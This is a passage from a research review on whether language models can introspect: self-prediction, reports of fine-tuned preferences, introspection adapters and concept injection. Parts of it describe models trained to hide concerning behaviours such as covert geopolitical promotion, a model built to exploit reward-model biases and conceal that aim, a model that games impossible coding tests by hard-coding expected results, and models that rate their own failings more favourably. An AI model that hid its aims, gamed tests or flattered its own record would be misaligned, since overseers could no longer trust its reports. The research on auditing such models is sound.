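Asking models about themselves had one clear effect, which was to make their predictions more favourable. In the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models predicted a lower rate for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge questions, they predicted a higher score for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

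Given this bias, the models may have known their own tendencies and denied them. Researchers who survey people often get around denial by showing them a list of behaviours and asking only how many apply, so that nobody has to admit to a particular one. They then estimate the true rate of a sensitive behaviour by comparing the average counts for lists with and without it. The experimenters tried this with six models on four evaluations, and the estimates were no better than chance. This makes hidden knowledge less likely but does not exclude it, since a model could misreport the count.

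Someone who cannot test a model directly would do better to ask how a capable AI agent would behave than how the model itself would. The answer should be about as accurate and less flattering. This advice is odd, but these results support it well.

### Training changes what the model has to predict

If a model does not know its own tendencies, a developer could try to teach it, but the training also changes the model's weights and may change those tendencies. Suppose the developer measures how often the model does something and trains it to report that figure. The training succeeds if the model's report is close to the measured figure, but the report is accurate only if it is close to how often the model does the thing after training. For example, a model that gives in to pushback 40% of the time might learn to say "40%" and, as a side effect, start giving in 25% of the time. Its report would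 then be 15 percentage points too high.

Measuring the behaviour again and retraining may only change it again. The developer needs a fixed point, meaning weights at which training on the measured behaviour no longer changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict themselves, but their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Binder and colleagues had allowed for a smaller version of this effect by training their outside models on the model's behaviour after it had been trained to predict itself, which if anything gave the outside models an advantage.

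Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to make the problem much less severe. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answers would change without a certain part of the prompt, and at the same time penalised any change in the answers themselves. The quantity that training minimised was

error on the explanations + λ × D(p₀ ‖ p)

where D measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers, p, have moved from the original ones, p₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The behaviour still drifted a little, and the explanations in the training data still described the original model. Yet where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its *new* behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the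 old behaviour better.

The effect persisted even when Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on Llama's explanations instead of its own, while still holding Qwen's behaviour near its starting point. The two models' explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations then matched its own behaviour 69% of the time instead of 88%, but they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's. This is hard to explain if Qwen was only memorising its training data.

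The experimenters also copied activations from one question to another at many points in the network and recorded the effect on Qwen's answer and on its explanation. The two effects were strongly correlated (0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty). The explanation therefore seems to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer, as it would if the model were simulating itself. But the penalty does not create self-knowledge by itself. *Would this change your answer?* tried a similar penalty on its more varied task, and although the model's ordinary behaviour barely changed, its predictions did not improve.

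### Self-knowledge in decisions

All these tests rely on models' self-reports. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead used two games modelled partly on experiments in which an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose record on earlier questions it has seen. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can sense its own confidence should keep the questions it would get right and pass the others to its teammate. Ackerman tested this by comparing each model's choices with its earlier answers to the same questions outside the game. The analysis also controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's length and topic and, where the data allowed, the model's estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

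Many models delegated questions they had got wrong more often than those they had got right, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. The remaining correlation between delegating and being wrong was weak, at most 0.3. Ackerman found a stronger correlation, nearly 0.5 for the best model, between the decision to delegate and how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the answer options. This suggests that the models have some internal signal of uncertainty and act on it, even though that signal is a poor guide to whether they are right.

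The models used this signal badly. Several delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better player alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

The Delegate Game has no outside model for comparison. Ackerman controlled for how difficult people would find the questions, but a model might still use general information about which questions are difficult for language models. Blandfort and Pawar found that models do poorly in almost the same subjects as one another, so this general information could predict much of a model's performance, at least by subject. An outside model trained on the tested model's record of right and wrong answers would be a stronger comparison.

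The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell *which* answer it would give. It sees a question it has answered before, learns that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. It does not see the earlier answer, so it can avoid it only by working out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answer just because the prompt has changed, so in a control condition the prompt said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. If a model changes its answer in a share n of control cases and a share g of game cases, its score is

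(g − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game would score 0.375. A perfect score of 1 would require it to change every answer in the game.

Many recent models scored above zero, but at best they changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Some may have done this without knowing their earlier answer, for example by choosing at random or picking an implausible option. Random choices would be right no more often than chance, and implausible ones would rarely match the model's original second choice, so Ackerman checked for both patterns. Ackerman also checked whether the model had become more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. In an interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, when GPT-4.1 changed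 its answer, it switched to its original second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones. A random choice among the three remaining options would give 33%.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can anticipate its own short answers without special training. Oddly, though, models were more likely to change answers they had given with low confidence. If a model could identify its original answers, the most confident ones should have been the easiest to identify and avoid. The instruction to choose differently may simply weaken the model's preference for its first choice, which would change the answer only when the second choice was nearly as likely.

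### Why both kinds of result can be right

Distinguishing single answers from tendencies resolves most of the disagreement. A model about to write "Fuji" has activations that represent "Fuji", and fine-tuning can teach it to report a property of that word. The model has no such state for "I give in to pushback 40% of the time", because that figure describes many conversations and the model computes only one at a time. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation, and their fine-tuning results fit it. Training on single prompts improved predictions for single prompts but not for tendencies. Training on measured rates improved direct reports of those rates but not predictions from the exact items.

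How much models differ in the behaviour being predicted also matters. The second character of a continuation depends on the exact word a model chooses. Another model may choose a different word, and it can't learn millions of such choices from 30,000 examples. Giving in to "Are you sure?" probably follows patterns that many models share and that are visible in records of their behaviour. GPT-4o could therefore learn to predict Llama's sycophancy as well as Llama could, while remaining much worse than Llama at predicting Llama's words.

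Training explains some of the remaining difference. The largest advantages appeared in models trained on tens of thousands of examples. Song and colleagues tested models without such training, and most of the tendency forecasts also came from models without it. Ackerman's games are an exception, and the effects there were modest.

The hint experiments still conflict, and no one has run the test that would best separate similarity from exclusive access. An experimenter could train two models on the same data with different random starting weights, then have each predict the behaviour of both. If each predicted the other as well as itself, similarity would explain the advantage. A developer might not care about the difference, since another company's model would still predict a model's behaviour less accurately than the model itself. But a developer who wants to know how a model would answer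 one short prompt can run the prompt, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Self-prediction would be far more useful for long or rare situations that are expensive to test, and in those situations models have so far shown almost no advantage over other predictors.

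## Reporting what fine-tuning has changed

Most of the tendencies in these forecasts came from ordinary training, so experimenters had to measure them, and general knowledge of AI systems predicted them about as well as self-report did. With fine-tuning, experimenters can give a model a new tendency without describing it in the training data, then ask the model what it tends to do. *Tell Me About Yourself* found that models fine-tuned on risk-seeking or risk-averse economic choices could describe how they made such choices. But a guess between these two labels would be right half the time, so researchers later asked models for more detail.

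### Preferences learned from choices alone

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for numbers. Theirs is the experiment with five hidden preferences that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examined. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, each choosing one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The two options differed in five attributes, and the character picked the one with the higher score:

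score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled to be comparable, and p₁ to p₅ are the character's random preferences. The table shows an invented example.

| Attribute | Preference shown in choices | Condo A | Condo B | Preference the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Natural light | 40 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −10 |
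| Quiet | −20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −60 |
| Walkability | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Condo A scores 44 and condo B scores 56, so this Macbeth takes the smaller one. The models learn only from choices like this one.

After training, the experimenters had each model make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to find the five preferences that best explained them. These learned preferences correlated closely with the intended ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini). In separate conversations, they gave the model two options and asked it to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute, not which option it preferred. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers.

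They then calculated the correlation between the learned preferences, aᵢ, and the reported ones, bᵢ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

In the invented case, the averages ā and b̄ are 10 and 0. The top of the fraction is 5,000 and the bottom is √(11,600 × 7,400) ≈ 9,265, so r ≈ 0.54. GPT-4o's actual reports also had a correlation of 0.54 across all the characters, and GPT-4o mini's had 0.50. Both correlations are far above chance, but a model can reach 0.54 and still make several errors. In the invented case, the model correctly reports a strong preference for floor area and gets the direction wrong for both ceiling height and natural light.

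Because the preferences were random, a model could not have guessed them from common sense unless fine-tuning had left some of its original preferences in place. The near-zero correlations for the models without fine-tuning rule out that possibility.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their preferences. They fine-tuned each model on the correct preferences of 50 characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest figure the researchers knew of for people describing their own choices, about 0.80. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense could explain much of the initial correlation for the new characters, because it shapes both the imagined choices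 and the reports. Some of the rise may come from practice at expressing preferences as numbers.

The experiment doesn't show privileged access, because it includes no outside model trained on the same 5,000 choices for comparison. The experimenters got the correct answers by running a regression on each model's choices, which anyone with a record of those choices could do. Since the reports were scored against the regression's result, none could be more accurate than it. Like GPT-3.5 when it identified Paris from distances, the models stated a fact that their training data only implied. Plunkett and colleagues left open whether the reports came from the process that makes the choices or from a description that fine-tuning had stored alongside it.

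### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson and colleagues studied this question in October 2026 with open models, whose computations they could inspect. They trained adapters for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 characters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with four and eight billion parameters were negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers could not fully explain this.

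In a better-tuned run, the largest model learned to make the intended choices long before it could report its preferences accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, the preferences shown in its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The two checkpoints therefore chose similarly, but the later one described its choices much more accurately, even though the training data contained only choices.

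To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one group of layers after another, starting from either end of the network. In the later version, choices and reports responded to the removal five or six layers earlier, so the preferences seem to have moved towards the beginning of the network during training. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the layers that put information into words to use it.

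They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and had failed to report accurately when the adapter covered all of them. An adapter restricted to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports. Adapters restricted to later layers produced reports with correlations of about zero or below, so the smaller number of trainable weights does not explain the improvement. This is stronger evidence than the layer removal because they controlled where the model could store the preferences. It doesn't explain why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the larger model without such a restriction.

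The delay may occur only in some models and conditions. In Gemma 4 31B, reports either improved together with choices or stayed poor. The Qwen model's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training if it could reason in writing first. A model that reasons in writing might make a few trial choices and infer its preferences from them, so information stored in late layers could still reach the report through the text.

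### Parts shared by choosing and reporting

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to identify which models report accurately without checking the reports. They trained small adapters on top of the early and late versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, each for one new character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both versions made good choices with their adapters, but only the late version reported accurately.

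For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting. They did this by gradually turning the adapter up from zero and dividing the resulting change in the output among its parts. They then compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity. Suppose an adapter has three parts that contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choosing. If the same parts contribute 2, 2 and 0 to reporting, the similarity is 0.89. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.10.

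The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In both groups, reporting relied most on layer 38. Choosing relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones, which fits the idea that their preferences were stored too late in the network.

These contributions are estimates, so the experimenters checked them by switching off most of the adapter. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task remained. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the effect. If their reports had come from a separately stored description, the parts used for choosing should have had little effect on the reports.

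However, all the accurate reporters in this comparison were built on the late version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so the similarity score could partly reflect some other difference between the versions. A second analysis avoided this problem by using only the early version, which reported some characters' preferences better than others'. Similarity still correlated with accuracy, but only weakly (0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38).

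The scores also overlapped too much to classify an individual model. A high score was good evidence of accurate reporting, but a low score was not very informative. The task was narrow, with five preferences combined by simple addition. Without restrictions on the layers, only models with about 30 billion parameters accurately reported trained preferences. As with any shared cause, even a perfect overlap would not show that a model examines its own decisions.

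### Training an adapter to report

Many fine-tuned models cannot describe how they have changed, so other researchers have trained adapters to make them do so. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each with a known change. They then trained a single adapter, A, to work with all of them. Training minimised the average over all copies of

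−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

where Mᵢ is one copy, q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the correct answer for that copy. Training adjusts A and leaves the copies unchanged. Since A and the question are the same every time, only the differences between the copies can indicate which answer is right. After training, the researchers can add A to a copy that it has never been combined with.

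In the first test, each copy had a favourite topic that it mentioned only when the user's message began with a certain code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76. Without it, answers to direct questions scored 1.21, and guesses based on the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

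The skill was very specific to the training task. A second adapter, trained on copies that had learned to write stories about one news event, recovered the headline with an average score of 4.22. But the two adapters scored only 1.25 and 1.22 on each other's task. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the secret code, it failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suggest that this task may be inherently harder. A program can check a password using only a scrambled version of it, so someone who reads the program can see what it does after a correct password but not what the password is.

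Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and far more varied changes. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the trained behaviors ranged from constantly mentioning tidal pools to playing an expert who downplays fire risks. They also added a second training stage that taught the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones, which reduced invented answers and improved accuracy.

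The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigates each model with a tool and submits ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any of them is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best other tool that looks inside the model. These rates depend on the agent's skill and its ten guesses as well as the tool, so they do not measure how often the models described themselves correctly.

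Larger models gained more from an adapter. In tests on new behaviours of familiar kinds, the share of correct reports with the adapter was 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it was below 10% at every size. Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, but less on unfamiliar models. Going from one category to seven raised Qwen3-14B's share of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on familiar kinds of behaviour. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

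The most relevant test for questions about a model's original training used behaviours the model had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter on copies of a model that already gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another on copies of a model that already cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. With the adapters, the models reported these behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the experimenters added the behaviour after training the adapter. Without an adapter, neither model reported its behaviour.

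This drop is unsurprising because the existing behaviour was present in every training copy but was never part of a correct answer, so training pushed the adapter towards ignoring it. It is more surprising that any correct reports remained. On an unmodified model, however, many reports were false and described behaviours from the adapter's own training data.

### Sixteen behaviours and no aim

In another test, Shenoy and colleagues used a model that earlier researchers had built to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during post-training. The model had 52 behaviours that served this single aim, and the earlier researchers had trained it to conceal the aim.

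The experimenters asked the model 100 general questions about itself. Without the adapter, it reported two of the 52 behaviours. With the adapter it reported 16, although the adapter's training had required it to report only one behaviour per model. The model's makers had trained in 15 of the 16 directly, and the model had generalised to the other. None of its answers stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

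The aim would be more useful to an auditor than the list. A list of 16 behaviours gives no direct information about the other 36, or about what the model would do in a new situation. Someone who knew the aim could predict many of these behaviours from the biases of reward models. An auditor might guess the aim from the list, but that would be an inference any outsider could make from the same evidence, not something the model had reported.

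The sixteenth behaviour suggests that there was something general to report, because a model that had learned only separate habits would have no obvious reason to acquire a related one that it wasn't trained on. The adapter may have omitted the aim because most of its training answers described what a model does, not why, so it had few examples of naming one. Alternatively, the model's behaviours may follow a common pattern that the model does not represent as an aim. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by training an adapter on other models with known aims, using answers that state the aim, and then trying it on this model.

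### Unintended changes and memorised models

In the studies described so far, researchers chose every change in advance, but fine-tuning also has unintended side effects. A company might fine-tune a model on customer service conversations and unknowingly make it more willing to answer dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (August 2026) trained adapters to report such effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face and measured how readily each complied with 1,523 harmful requests, compared with the original model.

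The adapters had to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as financial harm. Yoshida and colleagues also designed a new adapter that processes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately. The table gives accuracy in the hardest test, where both the models and the categories were new.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
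| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer in the training data | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| A classifier trained on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| The standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| The new adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter did worse than always giving the same answer, and the new one was clearly better only for Qwen. In a test with familiar models and new categories, the classifier had the highest average score. Unlike a classifier, adapters can also describe the change, and their descriptions were consistently better than those the fine-tuned models gave without an adapter.

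Part of the difficulty is that an adapter can memorise its training models. In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, showed that an ordinary introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B had memorised its 520 training models after about 300 steps. Further training slightly reduced its accuracy on AuditBench. To create more training models cheaply, Boëlle and colleagues averaged the weights of existing ones:

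θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two fine-tuned models and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Such a mixture usually shows both models' behaviours to some degree, so the adapter learned to describe both. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. Most answers were still wrong. Averaging also cannot introduce a behaviour that neither original model had.

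Questions that give no hint about the change are even harder to answer. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a whole copy of Qwen3-14B to describe weight changes that they temporarily added to it. They included empty and random changes so that the model would learn to report when nothing had been learned. On changes that were not in its training data, the model correctly described 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts at least once in 100 attempts.

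### The model's own knowledge or a new instrument

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter draws out knowledge the model already has, because very small adapters also work. On Qwen3-14B, a single-layer adapter that could add only multiples of one direction was 69% as effective as the full adapter. A fixed vector, which is the same for every fine-tuned model, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Such a vector cannot contain the answers for many different models, so the specific content of a correct report must come from the fine-tuned model.

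Yoshida and colleagues found related evidence by copying internal outputs between models that had become safer and models that had become riskier. Copying the outputs of the original weights in late layers changed the verdict more than copying the outputs of the adapters did. This suggests that the verdict depends heavily on the original weights. But the inputs to those late layers had already passed through the introspection adapter in earlier layers, so the experiment does not fully separate the original weights' contribution from the adapter's.

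Other results make the adapter look more like a measuring instrument that needs calibrating, because whether it reports a behaviour depends partly on the examples it was trained on. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless role-play in the adapter's training data, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The examined models were the same, so the difference came from the adapter. The false reports on unmodified models also reflected the adapter's training rather than the models' behaviour.

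Outsiders can extract similar information if they have access to the model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared fine-tuned models with their originals on random web text. For many narrowly fine-tuned models, an AI agent could infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the differences in activations over the first few tokens. *LoRAcles* trained language models to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. These models achieved the best results on AuditBench at the time and had some success at describing secret triggers, but they too were prone to inventing answers and found only the most prominent changes.

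Models seem to need training to read weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a general-purpose language model without special training. The model could do arithmetic on a network's weights, but its account of what the network recognised came largely from what it already knew about public datasets. Outside readers and introspection adapters both overcome this by learning from many labelled examples.

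A fine-tuned model therefore contains information about how it has changed, but an adapter can supply much of the ability to report it. A fair test of privileged access should give the outside reader the same weights and labelled examples as the adapter. The results from *LoRAcles* suggest that this reader could do at least as well as the adapter. An adapter's success is also weak evidence of what the model can report without one, which was very little in the Qwen3 tests.

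It is also unclear whether an adapter detects a model's current behaviour or only traces of its past training. To test this, an experimenter could fine-tune a model to mention tidal pools, train it further until it stopped, and then ask it about the habit with the adapter attached. If the model still reported the habit, the adapter would be detecting part of its training history. The report could be useful to an auditor, but it would be wrong about what the model does now.

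## Noticing changes to internal states

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights permanently, but an experimenter can also change a model's activations for a single reply without changing its weights. These momentary changes are the cleanest test of privileged access because neither the training data nor the prompt can reveal whether one was made. The experimenter decides whether to make the change long after training has ended, and the prompt's text is the same either way. If the model's first words correctly state whether anything happened, it also can't have inferred the answer from what it had already written. An outside model reading the same conversation could only guess whether the activations were changed.

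### Injecting a concept

Lindsey first described the standard version of this test, called concept injection, in 2025. It begins with finding a pattern of activations that represents a concept. For "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

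v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, so v mostly represents bread. To inject the concept, the experimenter adds αv to the activations h at that layer, where α sets the strength.

The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named the right one. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own words. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought.

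Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Neither gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a true false-alarm rate of at most about 3%. The 20% success rate is therefore hard to explain as guessing. Other Claude models generally did worse.

The model often failed to report weak injections, while strong ones took over its reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

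Opus 4.1 also did much worse when Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Even successful replies often included details that nobody could check, such as descriptions of how the thought felt.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

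Lindsey also tested whether a model can distinguish its own output from words someone else has put in its reply. The experimenter asked Claude to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but then wrote an answer such as "bread" in Claude's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. That answer alone doesn't require access to internal states, because another model reading the conversation could also tell that "bread" was unrelated to the sentence.

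In the informative version, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word in its reply with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say.

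This is good evidence that the model uses an internal state, although here that state led it to a false conclusion about who had chosen the word. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, while the model was best at reporting injected thoughts when they were injected about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

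### Detecting a change without identifying it

Researchers have since repeated the basic test on open models. In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald reported results for 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
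|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

These rates are not directly comparable. The Qwen and Llama figures leave out incoherent replies and use the best layer for each measure. Gemma's figures come from a fairly weak injection, and a stronger one raised its detection rate to about 39%.

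The gap between the first two columns fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that models often detect an injection and then guess its content. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the experimenters had injected. If Qwen had partial access to the content, these guesses should have been related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

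Two further experiments separated detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald inserted the concept into the conversation as a stray word from the model. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24% at one layer, but detection never rose by more than about 11 percentage points at any layer. In the second, they stopped the injection when the model began to reply, and correct naming fell sharply. The model therefore seems to name the concept correctly largely because the injection makes that word more likely as it writes.

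*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes an experiment on two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron. The experimenters injected a concept into each model and wrote the start of its reply, including the claim to have detected a thought. They then checked which word the model ranked as most likely to come next. Injecting "lightning" into Mamba-3 moved that word from 18,967th to first. The right word ranked first for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. The paper acknowledges that these results don't show that either model would have noticed the injection unprompted.

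### Ruling out a bias towards "yes"

A model can name an injected concept without detecting the injection, so the main evidence for privileged access is the model's "yes" when asked whether it notices one. But an injection might make a model answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answered "no", and injection did not increase the number of "yes" answers.

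Smaller models can fail this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and tested 40 combinations of layer and strength. It concluded that stronger injections made the models more biased towards "yes", not more sensitive to the injection. Results for Qwen3-235B were mixed. Lederman and Mahowald found little bias on simple factual questions, but at one of the better settings the model claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, although it reported injections more often than that.

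Asking the model where a change was made, rather than whether there was one, can avoid the problem of a tendency to say "yes". In *Introspection via localization* (Godet, 2025), the model read five sentences, one of which had a concept injected into its activations. The experimenter supplied the start of the answer, and the model had only to add the sentence's number. Models with about a billion parameters did better than the 20% expected from guessing, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% at its best layer, although that figure comes from only 50 predictions.

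Readers of Godet's post asked whether the injection might make the model choose the altered sentence regardless of the question. Godet replaced the question with "Which sentence do you prefer?" and accuracy fell to chance. But when another reader asked Qwen 2.5 14B about the sentences' abstractness, the model picked the altered sentence at least as often as when asked about an injected thought. The injected patterns may have made a sentence seem more abstract. If so, the model could have identified the right sentence by its altered meaning, without representing the change as a change to its own activations.

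*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, made the task harder by offering ten positions and the option of answering "none", and took the first output token as the answer. Three small open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. With no injection, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B answered "none" in 89% and 88% of trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 63%. When the experimenters labelled the positions with digits in a random order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one.

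The experimenters had chosen concepts that worked well in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts in general. When they injected random patterns of the same size, accuracy fell below chance. Similarly, Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in only nine of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength than the one that worked best for concepts. These results count against the simple explanation that a model merely reacts to unusually large activations.

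### Altered activations or an unusual situation

Lindsey's experiment can't separate detecting an injection from detecting that something is odd, because the situation is odd in exactly the trials with an injection. In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added "gaslight" trials, in which the oddity came from the text. Instead of changing the activations directly, they used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

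Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the original version, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called the gaslight trials injections, which is arguably reasonable given that they had no better option. The models still failed when Singh and colleagues added a third option, "the text was manipulated". Llama did little better than chance and favoured the injection option, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed to distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated text.

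These results weaken the claim that models monitor their activations for interference. They don't remove the evidence for privileged access, because the text in the original experiment was the same with and without an injection, as Singh and colleagues accept. A model that detects only that something is unusual still has information that a reader of the text lacks, but it can't tell whether the cause is its prompt or an edit to its activations. Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two.

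### When the text gives the answer away

Experiments that derive labels from a model's activations without changing the activations provide much weaker evidence. When Singh and colleagues shuffled such labels to break their link with the text's meaning, models did little better than always giving the most common answer.

They also tested whether a model could learn from examples to predict labels for new sentences, where the labels were based on the main direction in which the model's activations varied from sentence to sentence. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the representations of the sentences before the first layer, where the model has not yet processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifier did as well as the model or better.

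Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a task that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had designed to test whether models can report the strength of their own beliefs. A prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and one of three labels would show how strongly the model's activations favoured Paris. When Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", it predicted the labels for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma itself. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 50% and 46%.

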